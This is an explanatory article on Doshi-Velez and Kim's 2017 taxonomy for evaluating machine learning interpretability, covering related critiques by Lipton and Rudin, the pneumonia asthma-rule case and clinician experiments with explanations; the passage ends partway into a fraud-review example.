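# Doshi-Velez and Kim's taxonomy for evaluating interpretability

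## What did Doshi-Velez and Kim propose in 2017?

Interpretable machine learning tries to make machine learning systems understandable to people. Its methods range from building models simple enough to read line by line to analyzing neural networks that have already been trained. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard and Been Kim of Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, asked how to tell whether such methods work, a question many of their colleagues had left to intuition. Their paper, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defines interpretability, explains when people need it, and classifies the ways to test it.

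### Trained models and why people struggle to read them

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure sets them automatically by running the model on examples with known answers (past loan applicants and whether they repaid, for instance), measuring the error, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many times. The trained model then uses the final, fixed parameters to turn a new input into an output such as a credit score.

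People who call a model opaque, or a black box, usually mean that its parameters are hard to understand even when they are available. Anyone who has a trained model's file can look up every number in it, but a neural network passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic and may have millions of parameters, few of which mean anything on their own. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, point out that releasing a system's code and parameters lets outsiders run and test it, but reading them may yield little insight.

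One way around the problem is to build an inherently interpretable model, for which, as Kim and Doshi-Velez put it, the model and its explanation are the same. A standard example is a sparse linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, so a reader has fewer to look at. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are another example. The limits are mostly practical. In computer vision, opaque networks beat other models by a wide margin, and a company with years of work in an existing model may be unable to start again.

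The other way is post-hoc explanation, which describes a trained model's behaviour without changing the model. A researcher can train a simpler model to imitate the original and examine that instead, or find the past cases that most influenced a prediction. Another type, feature attribution, scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output.

Even in tiny cases, the right attribution scores are open to argument. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a tutorial for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), used the example of a bookselling profit that is the product of three numbers. From one year to the next, the numbers rise from 4, 1 and 3 to 5, 2 and 4, and the profit rises from 12 to 40, a gain of 28. Changing only the first number adds 3 to the profit, changing only the second adds 12, and changing only the third adds 4. These add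 up to 19. The other 9 comes from the numbers changing together, and an attribution method has to assign it somehow.

Post-hoc explanations can also be false. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately describes what the model computes. An inherently interpretable model avoids this problem because it has no separate explanation that could be wrong.

Some post-hoc work examines the network's internals. The 2017 tutorial had a heading for this work and gave three warnings about it: the findings might give nobody anything to act on; it was unclear whether to study single neurons, whole layers or something in between; and datasets labelled with human concepts were often missing. Research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal components and their causal roles is now called mechanistic interpretability. In this field, a feature is a property represented inside a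 network, such as a passage of text being in French, and a circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations, the numbers its units compute for a given input, as a combination of a few active features. In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim used "feature" in its older sense of an input variable, such as a patient's age.

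### "You'll know it when you see it"

Doshi-Velez and Kim found that researchers usually backed up a claim of interpretability in one of two ways. Some showed that a system was useful, in a practical application or a simplified version of one, and inferred that it must be interpretable somehow. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as sparse linear models or lists of if-then rules, and then presented an algorithm for finding good models within that class. The examples they cited of both approaches included their own earlier papers, and Kim acknowledged on a tutorial slide that she had made such claims in her work.

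Both habits, they wrote, rest largely on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They thought this had some merit, because a rule list looks understandable to people, and people are the right judges. But it is not enough for comparing two methods, or for knowing whether a result in one setting will hold in another.

Their example compared a model sparse in features with one sparse in prototypes. A feature-sparse model might predict from five input variables out of several hundred, while a prototype model compares each case with a few typical ones. The Bayesian Case Model, which Kim built with Cynthia Rudin and Julie Shah in 2014, can sort recipes into groups and present each group through one typical recipe (a taco, a basic crepe, a chocolate berry tart) and its most important ingredients. By count alone, three prototypes are simpler than five features, but each prototype is a whole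 recipe. Doshi-Velez and Kim called the basic units of an explanation cognitive chunks, and noted that a prototype can hold much more information than a feature. Researchers have to study people to learn whether they can handle similar numbers of prototypes and features, because counting the entries in a model doesn't show this.

They also asked whether all models in a supposedly interpretable class are equally interpretable. In an exercise in their tutorial slides, the audience follows a decision tree with three questions for a given input, then claps or stomps depending on where it ends. The third tree has more than twenty questions, and they also ask the audience for the system's overall logic and the input that mattered most. A similar exercise uses a rule set about going to the beach, which grows from two conditions to fifteen. They note that trees and rule sets may well suit a particular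 case, but no single method suits every case. They concluded that interpretability has little to do with understanding every detail of a model: "It's about knowing enough for your downstream tasks."

Their last question was whether all applications need the same kind of explanation. A clinician at a bedside has little time, while a scientist studying a large dataset may have days. They thought the matter was urgent in 2017. They counted more than 20,000 publications on interpretability in machine learning on Google Scholar from the previous five years, and they expected European Union law to require explanations for some automated decisions by 2018.

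### The definition and the three kinds of test

Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They took most of this wording from the Merriam-Webster dictionary and added "to a human", which makes interpretability depend on the reader as well as the system. A model that a statistician finds clear may be useless to a nurse. The definition doesn't explain "understandable", and Doshi-Velez and Kim conceded that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive. They proposed to let experiments supply the working definition, which therefore depends heavily on which experiments count.

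Doshi-Velez and Kim borrowed a rule from ordinary machine learning that an evaluation should match the claim it supports. Researchers who build a system for a specific purpose show that it serves that purpose, for example that a game-playing program beats a human player or that a classifier identifies star types astronomers care about. Researchers who propose a general method test it on a variety of benchmarks, which are standard datasets used across the field. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the same range for interpretability, from tests tied to one task to general tests.

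| Kind of evaluation | Who takes part | Task | Cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users, usually domain experts such as doctors | The real task, or a simpler or partial version of it | High: experts' time and careful design | Whether the explanation serves its purpose, for example whether users find more errors |
| Human-grounded | People, often lay people | A simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one | Middling: more participants to draw on, and cheaper ones | How good an explanation is in general, for example which form people grasp best under time pressure |
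| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | None; the researcher computes a proxy measure such as sparsity | Low | Whether one method beats another on the proxy; any conclusion about people depends on earlier tests with people |

In the tutorial, Kim and Doshi-Velez placed the types of evaluation on a spectrum, with the more valid ones costing more. They said application-grounded tests are the most valid but are expensive, and that it is hard to compare one person's results with another's.

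The comparison with benchmarks is weak for functionally-grounded tests, which use a proxy for interpretability instead of experiments on people. A standard image dataset comes with correct labels, so a program's score on it measures accuracy directly, but no dataset comes with correct labels for "understandable". Someone has to show first, with people, that the proxy tracks what people can use. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore thought these tests most appropriate for model classes that had already passed such a check, though they also allowed them for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. They raised the problem on one of their slides by asking whether a model with 5 units of sparsity will save more patients than a model with 10.

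### How the three kinds should connect

Doshi-Velez and Kim meant the classification as a starting point. They wanted each kind of test to inform the others, so that a proxy score would eventually predict something about real use, and they sketched a way to achieve this.

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a matrix *M* in which each row is a real task, each column is a method, and each cell *M<sub>ij</sub>* holds the measured performance of method *j* on task *i*. For example, one cell might record how well a decision tree of depth less than four helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States. Matrix factorisation, a technique also used to recommend films, then looks for a short list of numbers *u<sub>i</sub>* for each task and *v<sub>j</sub>* for each method, such that multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products approximates *M<sub>ij</sub>*. Tasks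 with similar lists have similar requirements. Once a few experiments have produced a list for a new task, the same calculation predicts which untried methods are worth trying on it.

The positions in these lists are the "latent dimensions" of interpretability, and they might correspond to something a person can name. Doshi-Velez and Kim guessed at some, such as how much time the user has, how expert the user is, and the number and form of the chunks in an explanation.

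Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged that filling the cells would be difficult because each one requires an experiment in a real application. They called for shared repositories of tasks with human assessors, like the open dataset collections machine learning researchers already had, and were rather optimistic that crowdsourcing would overcome the technical obstacles. In the meantime, they suggested, researchers could test the guesses about dimensions one at a time on simplified tasks, at much lower cost. Human-grounded evaluation therefore serves both as a cheaper substitute for the real application and as a way to find out which properties of an explanation are worth turning into a proxy.

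### From preprint to book chapter

Doshi-Velez and Kim posted the first version online in February 2017 as *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, and soon replaced it with a version with the present title. Kim presented the ICML tutorial in August. Its slides have slightly different names for the tests (application-based, cognition-based and function-based) and use "underspecification" for what the paper calls incompleteness, the unquantifiable gap in a problem's formalisation that Doshi-Velez and Kim think creates the need for explanations. In 2018 a reworked text appeared as a chapter in a Springer volume on explainable models in computer vision and machine learning. The chapter's longer reference list includes an essay by Zachary Lipton that the 2017 paper had not cited.

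### Lipton's related complaint

Lipton (2016) had made a similar diagnosis the year before in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He presented the paper at an ICML workshop on human interpretability that Kim had helped to organise, according to her speaker profile at Stanford Law School. It refined his April post for the data-science site KDnuggets, *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), in which he questioned the common view that logistic regression is interpretable and neural networks are black boxes.

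Lipton observed that many papers simply proclaim their models interpretable. He argued that either everyone agrees on a definition that nobody has written down, or the term is ill-defined and the claims have a "quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature suggested the latter. Much like Doshi-Velez and Kim, he traced the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between the formal objective a model optimises and what people care about once it is in use.

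Lipton proposed a different remedy. He divided interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, and then distinguished levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will converge to a unique solution.

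A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Linear models do well on algorithmic transparency, but to match a neural network's accuracy they often need heavily engineered inputs that nobody can interpret, so they lose decomposability. Their weights can also be misleading. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. A deep enough decision tree may be less transparent than a compact network. Lipton therefore asked researchers to say which sense of interpretability they mean. He thought they could show transparency directly, but that if they offered post-hoc explanations, they should fix an objective and give evidence that the explanations achieve it.

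Doshi-Velez and Kim kept one broad definition of interpretability and divided up the tests for it. On Lipton's terms, the builder of a small linear model can point to its short list of weights without further evidence. On theirs, this looks like the old habit of declaring a class of models interpretable, unless somebody has already shown that people understand such models. Lipton's own wording gives their view some support, since he defined simulatability by what a person can do in a "reasonable" time and granted that the word is subjective. He supposed that the ambiguity might span no more than several orders of magnitude.

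Lipton, however, saw more clearly the danger that an explanation may be unfaithful to the model. He described a system in which one model chooses actions and another learns to produce the kind of explanation that human players had given. The resulting text can be plausible and still fail to describe why the first model acted as it did. He warned that researchers who tune explanations to satisfy people may end up with misleading ones, whether they intend to or not. The 2017 taxonomy sorts tests by who takes part and what they do, and it has no separate category for whether an explanation is true of the model. Some of its tests would still catch a false explanation, because people who use it to predict the model's outputs will tend to get them wrong. But Doshi-Velez and Kim also listed a test in which people pick the better of two explanations, and they could easily pick one that is plausible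 but false.

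## When does a machine learning system need to be explained?

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought some machine learning systems don't need to be explained, and gave ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. They thought the need arises from incompleteness, when the people who set up a problem have left out something that matters and cannot quantify the omission. The need therefore depends more on the problem than on the model, so a fairly simple model may need an explanation in one job while a huge neural network may not in another.

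### The argument from incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim start from the claim that people cannot fully specify some of their goals. Engineers want a semi-autonomous car to be safe, but they may be unable to list every test that would establish its safety. A bank may want a credit-scoring system that doesn't discriminate, but not know all the hidden factors that could make it do so. Their longer list of such aims includes privacy, reliability, usability, trust and causality. Causality here means that a change the model predicts would also happen in the real system.

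If the score used to train and test a model leaves something out, training does not protect it and testing does not reveal its loss. Doshi-Velez and Kim called this a "fundamental barrier to optimization and evaluation".

Doshi-Velez and Kim then claimed that an explanation lets a person see the effects of a gap in how the problem was formalised. Someone who learns why a system rejected a loan can compare the reason with things they know that the system did not consider. People can often recognise an unfair reason even if they cannot define a fair decision. This claim is the most important step in the argument and has the least support in the paper. It holds only if the explanation is true of the model, the reader knows enough to spot a problem, and the problem lies in the part that the explanation covers. Doshi-Velez and Kim supported it with a remark by the psychologist Frank Keil and his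 colleagues that explanations may highlight an incompleteness, but not with any experiment on machine learning systems.

Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that explanations are one way to make the effects of gaps in a problem's formalization visible. They did not claim that seeing a gap closes it, or that a system with a good explanation is safe or fair. They described interpretability as a "popular fallback" for criteria that people cannot fully quantify, and acknowledged that research on fairness and privacy flourished without it once researchers had formal definitions.

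### Incompleteness and uncertainty

Doshi-Velez and Kim use the example of a missile to distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers who combine several sensor readings may be unsure where the missile is, but they can calculate how unsure they should be. Suppose one radar reading puts it 100 kilometres away, with a standard deviation of 3, and another puts it at 105, with a standard deviation of 4. If the errors are independent and average zero, the usual method weights each reading by the inverse of its variance. The combined estimate is 101.8 kilometres with a standard deviation of 2.4, which is more precise than either reading, and the engineers know roughly how far off it may be.

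If both radars share an unknown fault, the figure of 2.4 is wrong, and nobody could tell from the calculation. Doshi-Velez and Kim made the same contrast in machine learning terms. Researchers can quantify the variance that comes from a small dataset or a limited set of sensors, but choices such as using domain knowledge to select a model may introduce a bias that nobody can quantify.

A formula makes the difference clearer, though it is a gloss on the 2017 paper, which contains no such notation. Let *J(f)* be the score a researcher computes for a model *f*, and *U(f)* the model's real value to the people it affects. Then

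*U(f) = J(f) + g(f)*

where *g(f)* stands for everything that matters and that nobody specified. Uncertainty concerns *J*. A researcher with few test examples knows the score only within a margin, and more examples narrow the margin. They do nothing to narrow *g*, because they measure only *J*. The difference in value between two models is

*U(f<sub>1</sub>) − U(f<sub>2</sub>) = [J(f<sub>1</sub>) − J(f<sub>2</sub>)] + [g(f<sub>1</sub>) − g(f<sub>2</sub>)]*

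A researcher who chooses by score considers only the first bracket. If the first model scores higher but its disadvantage in the second bracket outweighs that lead, the researcher picks the worse model, however precisely the scores are measured. At best, an explanation shows a person something about the model that suggests *g* is bad, without giving a value for *g*.

### Five kinds of gap

Doshi-Velez and Kim illustrated incompleteness with five scenarios. The formula fits some better than others, and it fits safety most clearly. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and testing it on every possible input may be infeasible, so *g* includes whatever happens in the untested cases.

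In the ethics scenario, a lender may want a fair classifier, but its idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode. Even a lender that encodes protections for particular groups may miss a bias that nobody considered. Doshi-Velez and Kim cited word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in many language systems. Nobody set out to build gender bias into them, and researchers noticed it only afterwards.

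Objectives can also be mismatched, with the system optimising a proxy for the real goal. A clinical system might choose treatments for their effect on cholesterol and ignore how likely patients are to follow them, even though a treatment may do little for someone who stops taking it.

Scientific understanding differs from the other cases because there may be no score that comes close to measuring the goal. Scientists want knowledge but cannot completely define it, so they ask for explanations that they can turn into knowledge. The explanation is then close to what they want from the system, whereas in the safety case it is a way to check the system.

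Doshi-Velez and Kim's remaining scenario is a trade-off between objectives, such as privacy and prediction quality. People may have fully specified both objectives and still not know how one varies with the other, or how much of one to give up. It's less obvious here that explaining the model would fill this gap. A decision-maker might learn more from a chart of the combinations of privacy and accuracy that different models achieve.

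Doshi-Velez and Kim suspected that the kind of explanation people need depends partly on which part of the problem is incompletely specified and how severe the gap is. They asked researchers to describe this incompleteness in their papers.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The researchers compared models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On one dataset, neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a simple linear model, scored 0.77. The researchers nevertheless decided that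 the neural networks were too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression.

The reason came from a third system, which learned if-then rules and was less accurate than the networks. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-person account for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the team took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that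 lowered their risk.

In the formula, *J* was accuracy at predicting deaths in past records, and *g* included what would happen if doctors acted on the predictions. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so the asthma rule improved the test score. More test data of the same kind would have made the team more confident in a dangerous model.

The team inferred that the neural networks must have learned the asthma rule because they had trained on the same data, though nobody found the rule inside them. The team knew several ways to fix this problem, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but decided against using the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, Caruana and colleagues suggested that pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, which could have led the networks to learn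 that pregnancy lowers risk.

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues reused one of the original datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. Their model draws a separate curve for each input variable, adds a few terms for pairs of variables, and sums the results into a risk score. Doctors can inspect each curve and change it without affecting the others. The model scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It learned the asthma pattern again, but this time an expert could see it on a graph and flatten or redraw it. Other graphs showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The 1990s project had not recognised these patterns, and Caruana and colleagues suspected they had the same cause as the asthma pattern.

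This is good evidence that a readable model can expose problems that nobody was looking for. It is weaker evidence for explanations of opaque models, because the team never explained the networks. The rule showed the pattern, but doctors supplied the reason for it, and Caruana and colleagues warned against reading their graphs as causal. No trial tested the networks, so nobody knows how many patients they would have harmed or how many their greater accuracy would have helped.

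Whether the asthma pattern is a mistake depends on how people use the model. Caruana's lecture slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022) describe the unrepaired model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before it guides treatment. Insurers want to predict deaths under the care that patients actually receive. The same model can therefore fully solve the insurers' problem but leave a dangerous gap when it guides treatment.

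### Two exemptions

Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that a system doesn't need to be explained if its unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or if the problem has been studied and validated so well in real use that people trust the system even though it is imperfect. The paper gives three examples of exempt systems but doesn't say which condition each one meets. It notes that all three produce their outputs without human intervention, but that isn't enough to exempt a system, since a bank could also reject loans automatically.

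Postal code sorting easily qualifies for use without explanation, because the right answer for each envelope is well defined and a mistake usually just delays a letter. Aircraft collision avoidance can qualify only through validation, because a failure could kill everyone on board. Its goal is narrow, though, and engineers can state most of it in terms of distance and time. Because its exemption rests on testing, it should cover only the conditions tested.

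Ad servers are the hard case. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), which repeats both exemptions, places ad servers among systems whose mistakes have no severe consequences. This seems right for a single advertisement, since a person who sees an irrelevant one loses a few seconds.

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali et al., 2019) showed that Facebook's ad delivery skewed audiences along demographic lines even when advertisers set their targeting to be highly inclusive. The advertiser's budget and the ad's content each contributed significantly, through market effects and through Facebook's own predictions of how relevant the ad was to different groups. If the ad is for a job, some groups are less likely to hear of it, a harm that appears only in the total because each individual delivery looks harmless.

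The exemption for trivial consequences therefore has a flaw, because applying it requires knowing the consequences, and an incomplete formulation hides some of them. The statistician Roger Peng objected to a fixed line between exempt and non-exempt uses within days of the paper's release. In *When do we need interpretability?*, Peng (2017) wrote that a lack of interpretability is fine "until it's not". A film recommender may need no explanation until something goes wrong, when its engineers need to know which part to change. Peng expected the distinction between the two kinds of use to disappear eventually.

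Postal sorting is still a good example of a system that doesn't need to be explained. Ali and colleagues detected the skew by studying ad delivery from outside the system. Their result undermines the claim that ad servers are harmless, but it doesn't show that finding the harm required explaining the server's model.

### Can other means do the same work?

The ad study gives some support to the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who argued in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, which they may be able to reach in other ways. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, list three problems from her article. Doctors who cannot follow a system's reasoning may be unjustified in accepting its advice, fail to detect discrimination, and have no rational way to settle a disagreement with it.

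At least two of these have plausible substitutes. Hatherley and colleagues point out that information about a system's reliability can help doctors justify accepting or overriding its output. Auditors can look for discrimination by comparing outcomes between groups. Disagreement is harder, because a track record shows whether the doctor or the system is right more often, but not whether the system has missed something the doctor can see in this patient.

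Doshi-Velez and Kim can accept much of this, since they claimed only that explanation is one way to expose gaps. The remaining disagreement is about gaps nobody has thought of. An auditor must first choose what to measure, which moves a piece of *g* into *J*. In the pneumonia case, an auditor who compared predicted with recorded deaths among asthmatics would have found that the model did well, because asthmatic patients really did die less often. The rule looked wrong only to people who read it and thought about how doctors would use it.

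### Is validated accuracy enough?

The bioethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should care more about validated accuracy than about explanation. In effect, he extended the second exemption to a high-stakes field. Doctors often prescribe treatments without knowing how they work, and he thought they could use opaque but accurate systems in the same way. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, quote his warning that when people put explanations above careful testing, "patients suffer, resources are wasted".

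*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* rejects the comparison with drugs. Medicine already requires different levels of understanding for different tools. For example, only specialists may operate radiography machines, because people want to control the machines' failures. By this argument, how well a diagnostic system must be understood depends on which tool it most resembles. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* also says the need for explanation varies, and considers it plausible that doctors and patients will want more explanation while a system is in development or new to the clinic.

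The asthma rule is a problem for London only if "accuracy" means a score on past records. He asked for validation of an intervention's "practical merits", which is much more demanding. A trial that let the neural networks decide whom to admit, and then counted deaths, would measure much of what the test score left out. But it could have exposed asthmatic patients to the same harm. The 1990s team ruled out the networks while deciding whether to run a clinical trial, and it could see the danger in the readable rule before any patient was at risk. Explanation and validation are less opposed here than the debate suggests, because explanation helps decide what is safe enough to validate.

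Patients may also be owed more than accuracy. *"Just" accuracy?* takes seriously London's point about the limits of medical knowledge, but argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI systems allocate medical resources. A patient who loses a place in intensive care may reasonably want to know why, even if the system is usually right.

### Can an explanation mislead about the gap?

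Cynthia Rudin, who built the Bayesian Case Model with Kim, shares the worry about high-stakes decisions but rejects a common remedy, which is to explain a black box with a second model that imitates most of its behaviour. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it misrepresents the black box in the other 10%, and a reader doesn't know which cases those are.

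Even an explanation that matches a model's outputs may not show how the model works, because two models can reach the same answer from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

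Rudin also pointed out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to combine with the score themselves. She thought that many judges might not know this. A transparent model would let them see the omission.

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong if it covers every kind of explanation. "This model ignores the seriousness of the current crime" is true, useful and much shorter than the model. Her argument applies only to explanations that imitate the model's outputs, and this one doesn't. She also objected that partial explanations can leave out so much that they are useless. For example, a map of the pixels that influenced an image classifier may look nearly the same for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute", and it doesn't show how the network used those pixels.

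Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations without claiming that they are fully faithful. They argue that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and that doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons don't match how they reached a judgement. An approximate explanation may still help a doctor predict how a system will respond to a change in a patient's data. This is a fair defence of using explanations in everyday decisions, but it gives less support to the incompleteness argument. Someone looking for gaps judges the reason itself, and an explanation can predict outputs well while giving the wrong reason, as the imitation of COMPAS may have done.

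Rudin's alternative is to build interpretable models from the start. She denied that this usually reduces accuracy when the data consist of meaningful variables. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and interpreting the results helped her team correct the data and improve its predictions. Even with an interpretable model, the problem can be incomplete. The readable pneumonia model learned the same asthma pattern as the older ones, and someone who knew about intensive care had to correct it.

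## What happens when explanations are tested on real users doing real work?

Application-grounded evaluation tries to measure how explanations affect real users doing a real task or part of it. In the pneumonia project, the doctors recognised the danger of the asthma rule once the team showed it to them, but that was one rule in one meeting. Nobody measured how often doctors catch such a rule or whether they treat patients better afterwards.

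A partial task takes less time than the whole one, so more experts are willing to take part. With either kind of task, the researcher measures progress toward a goal of the application, such as catching more errors, finding new facts or discriminating less. One of Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples is a program that gives homework hints, which researchers judge by whether students do better on a later test.

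As an important baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim also call for measuring how well explanations written by people help other people do the same task. If a colleague's explanations improve a doctor's accuracy by ten points and a program's improve it by two, the program has room to improve. If neither helps, the problem may be the task, and a better algorithm may not fix it.

### How to design the test

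A sound test starts with the decision: who makes it, what information they have, and what counts as a good result. The next step is to compare users under at least three conditions, which Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, recommend as separate stages:

1. Users decide with their usual information and no model.
2. Users also see the model's output.
3. Users see the model's output and an explanation of it.

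The researcher randomly assigns cases or people to the conditions, uses cases with known right answers, and scores the users' decisions. The model's contribution is the difference in scores between unaided users and users who see its output. The explanation's contribution is the difference in scores between users who see only the output and users who also see the explanation.

Researchers who don't test users with the model's prediction alone may credit the explanation with gains that came from the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation of it. Of the 6-point total gain, the explanation added only 0.8 points, which was not statistically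 significant.

In a 2018 experiment by Scott Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in patients' blood oxygen during surgery, and they did better with a model and its explanations than on their own. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) points out that the experiment didn't test the anaesthetists with the model alone, so we can't tell whether the explanations helped.

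Another precaution is to use a sham explanation, which works like a placebo in a drug trial and shows whether users respond to an explanation's content or just to its presence. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which researchers shuffled the reasons behind suggested insulin doses without telling the doctors.

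The other precaution is to include cases where the model is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain, but the researchers showed participants only correct advice, which they acknowledged as a limitation. In such a test, anything that makes people agree with the model raises their score, even an explanation that would also lead them to accept its mistakes.

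### Clinicians choosing antidepressants

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez, deliberately gave clinicians some wrong advice. They recruited clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, mostly psychiatrists, and analysed the answers of 220 of them. Each clinician chose a drug for a series of invented patients, five times without advice and twelve times with a recommendation that appeared to come from a machine learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, two good ones for every bad one.

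Five specialists rated 24 drugs for each patient as the best choice (1), a fair one (0.5) or the worst (0), and each clinician's answer was scored with the specialists' most common rating for that drug. Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice and 0.356 with it. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have scored 0.667. Good advice raised their average to 0.384, not a significant gain over working alone, while bad advice lowered it significantly to 0.299.

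The recommendations came with no explanation, a placebo saying only that the advice came from the patient's diagnosis codes, a list of four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly led to the recommendation, or prescribing rules from two specialists. None of these made a significant difference when the advice was good. When it was bad, clinicians scored 0.298 with no explanation, 0.311 with the placebo, 0.262 with the list of facts and 0.327 with the specialists' rules.

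Jacobs and colleagues emphasized the score of 0.262, the only one significantly below the unaided average. But most of that drop also occurred when clinicians saw the bad advice without an explanation (0.298). The confidence intervals for the two scores overlap widely, so the experiment doesn't show that the list of facts made bad advice more harmful. None of the explanations reliably protected clinicians from bad advice in this experiment.

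The specialists' rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia, come close to the human baseline that Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted. They didn't measurably help either, which suggests that poor algorithmic explanations were not the only obstacle. But the rules were general, and a colleague's reasons for a particular recommendation might have worked better.

Clinicians who said they knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it. The experiment was a partial task, since the clinicians worked online and did not treat patients.

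### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing the claim behind the incompleteness argument, that an explanation lets people see a flaw that the score doesn't capture. The researchers deliberately built flaws into the AI models. For example, one model was trained to predict a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's account of the experiment (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

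Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. They saw each patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray. Each clinician was to judge two cases unaided, three with a standard model's predictions and three with a biased model's. The study randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to also see explanations, which were heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on.

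Unaided clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. The explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss (the published figures are rounded), with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have helped a little or done slight harm, but they clearly did not restore clinicians' unaided accuracy.

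According to Malcom and Smith, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant things, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this could have discounted the prediction. Sarah Jabbour, the lead researcher, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction but leaves the reader to work out why, a weakness Rudin had pointed out. The asthma rule was easier to judge because it was a sentence about a disease the doctors knew well. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on heat maps to expose bias, but it provides little evidence about explanations in words or rules.

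### Two fraud experiments with different results

Both medical experiments used written cases. Jesus and colleagues instead had professional fraud analysts review real payments to an online shop with the shop's own model. The model gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The shop automatically accepts payments that score below 500 and rejects those that score above 617, and analysts review most of the rest.

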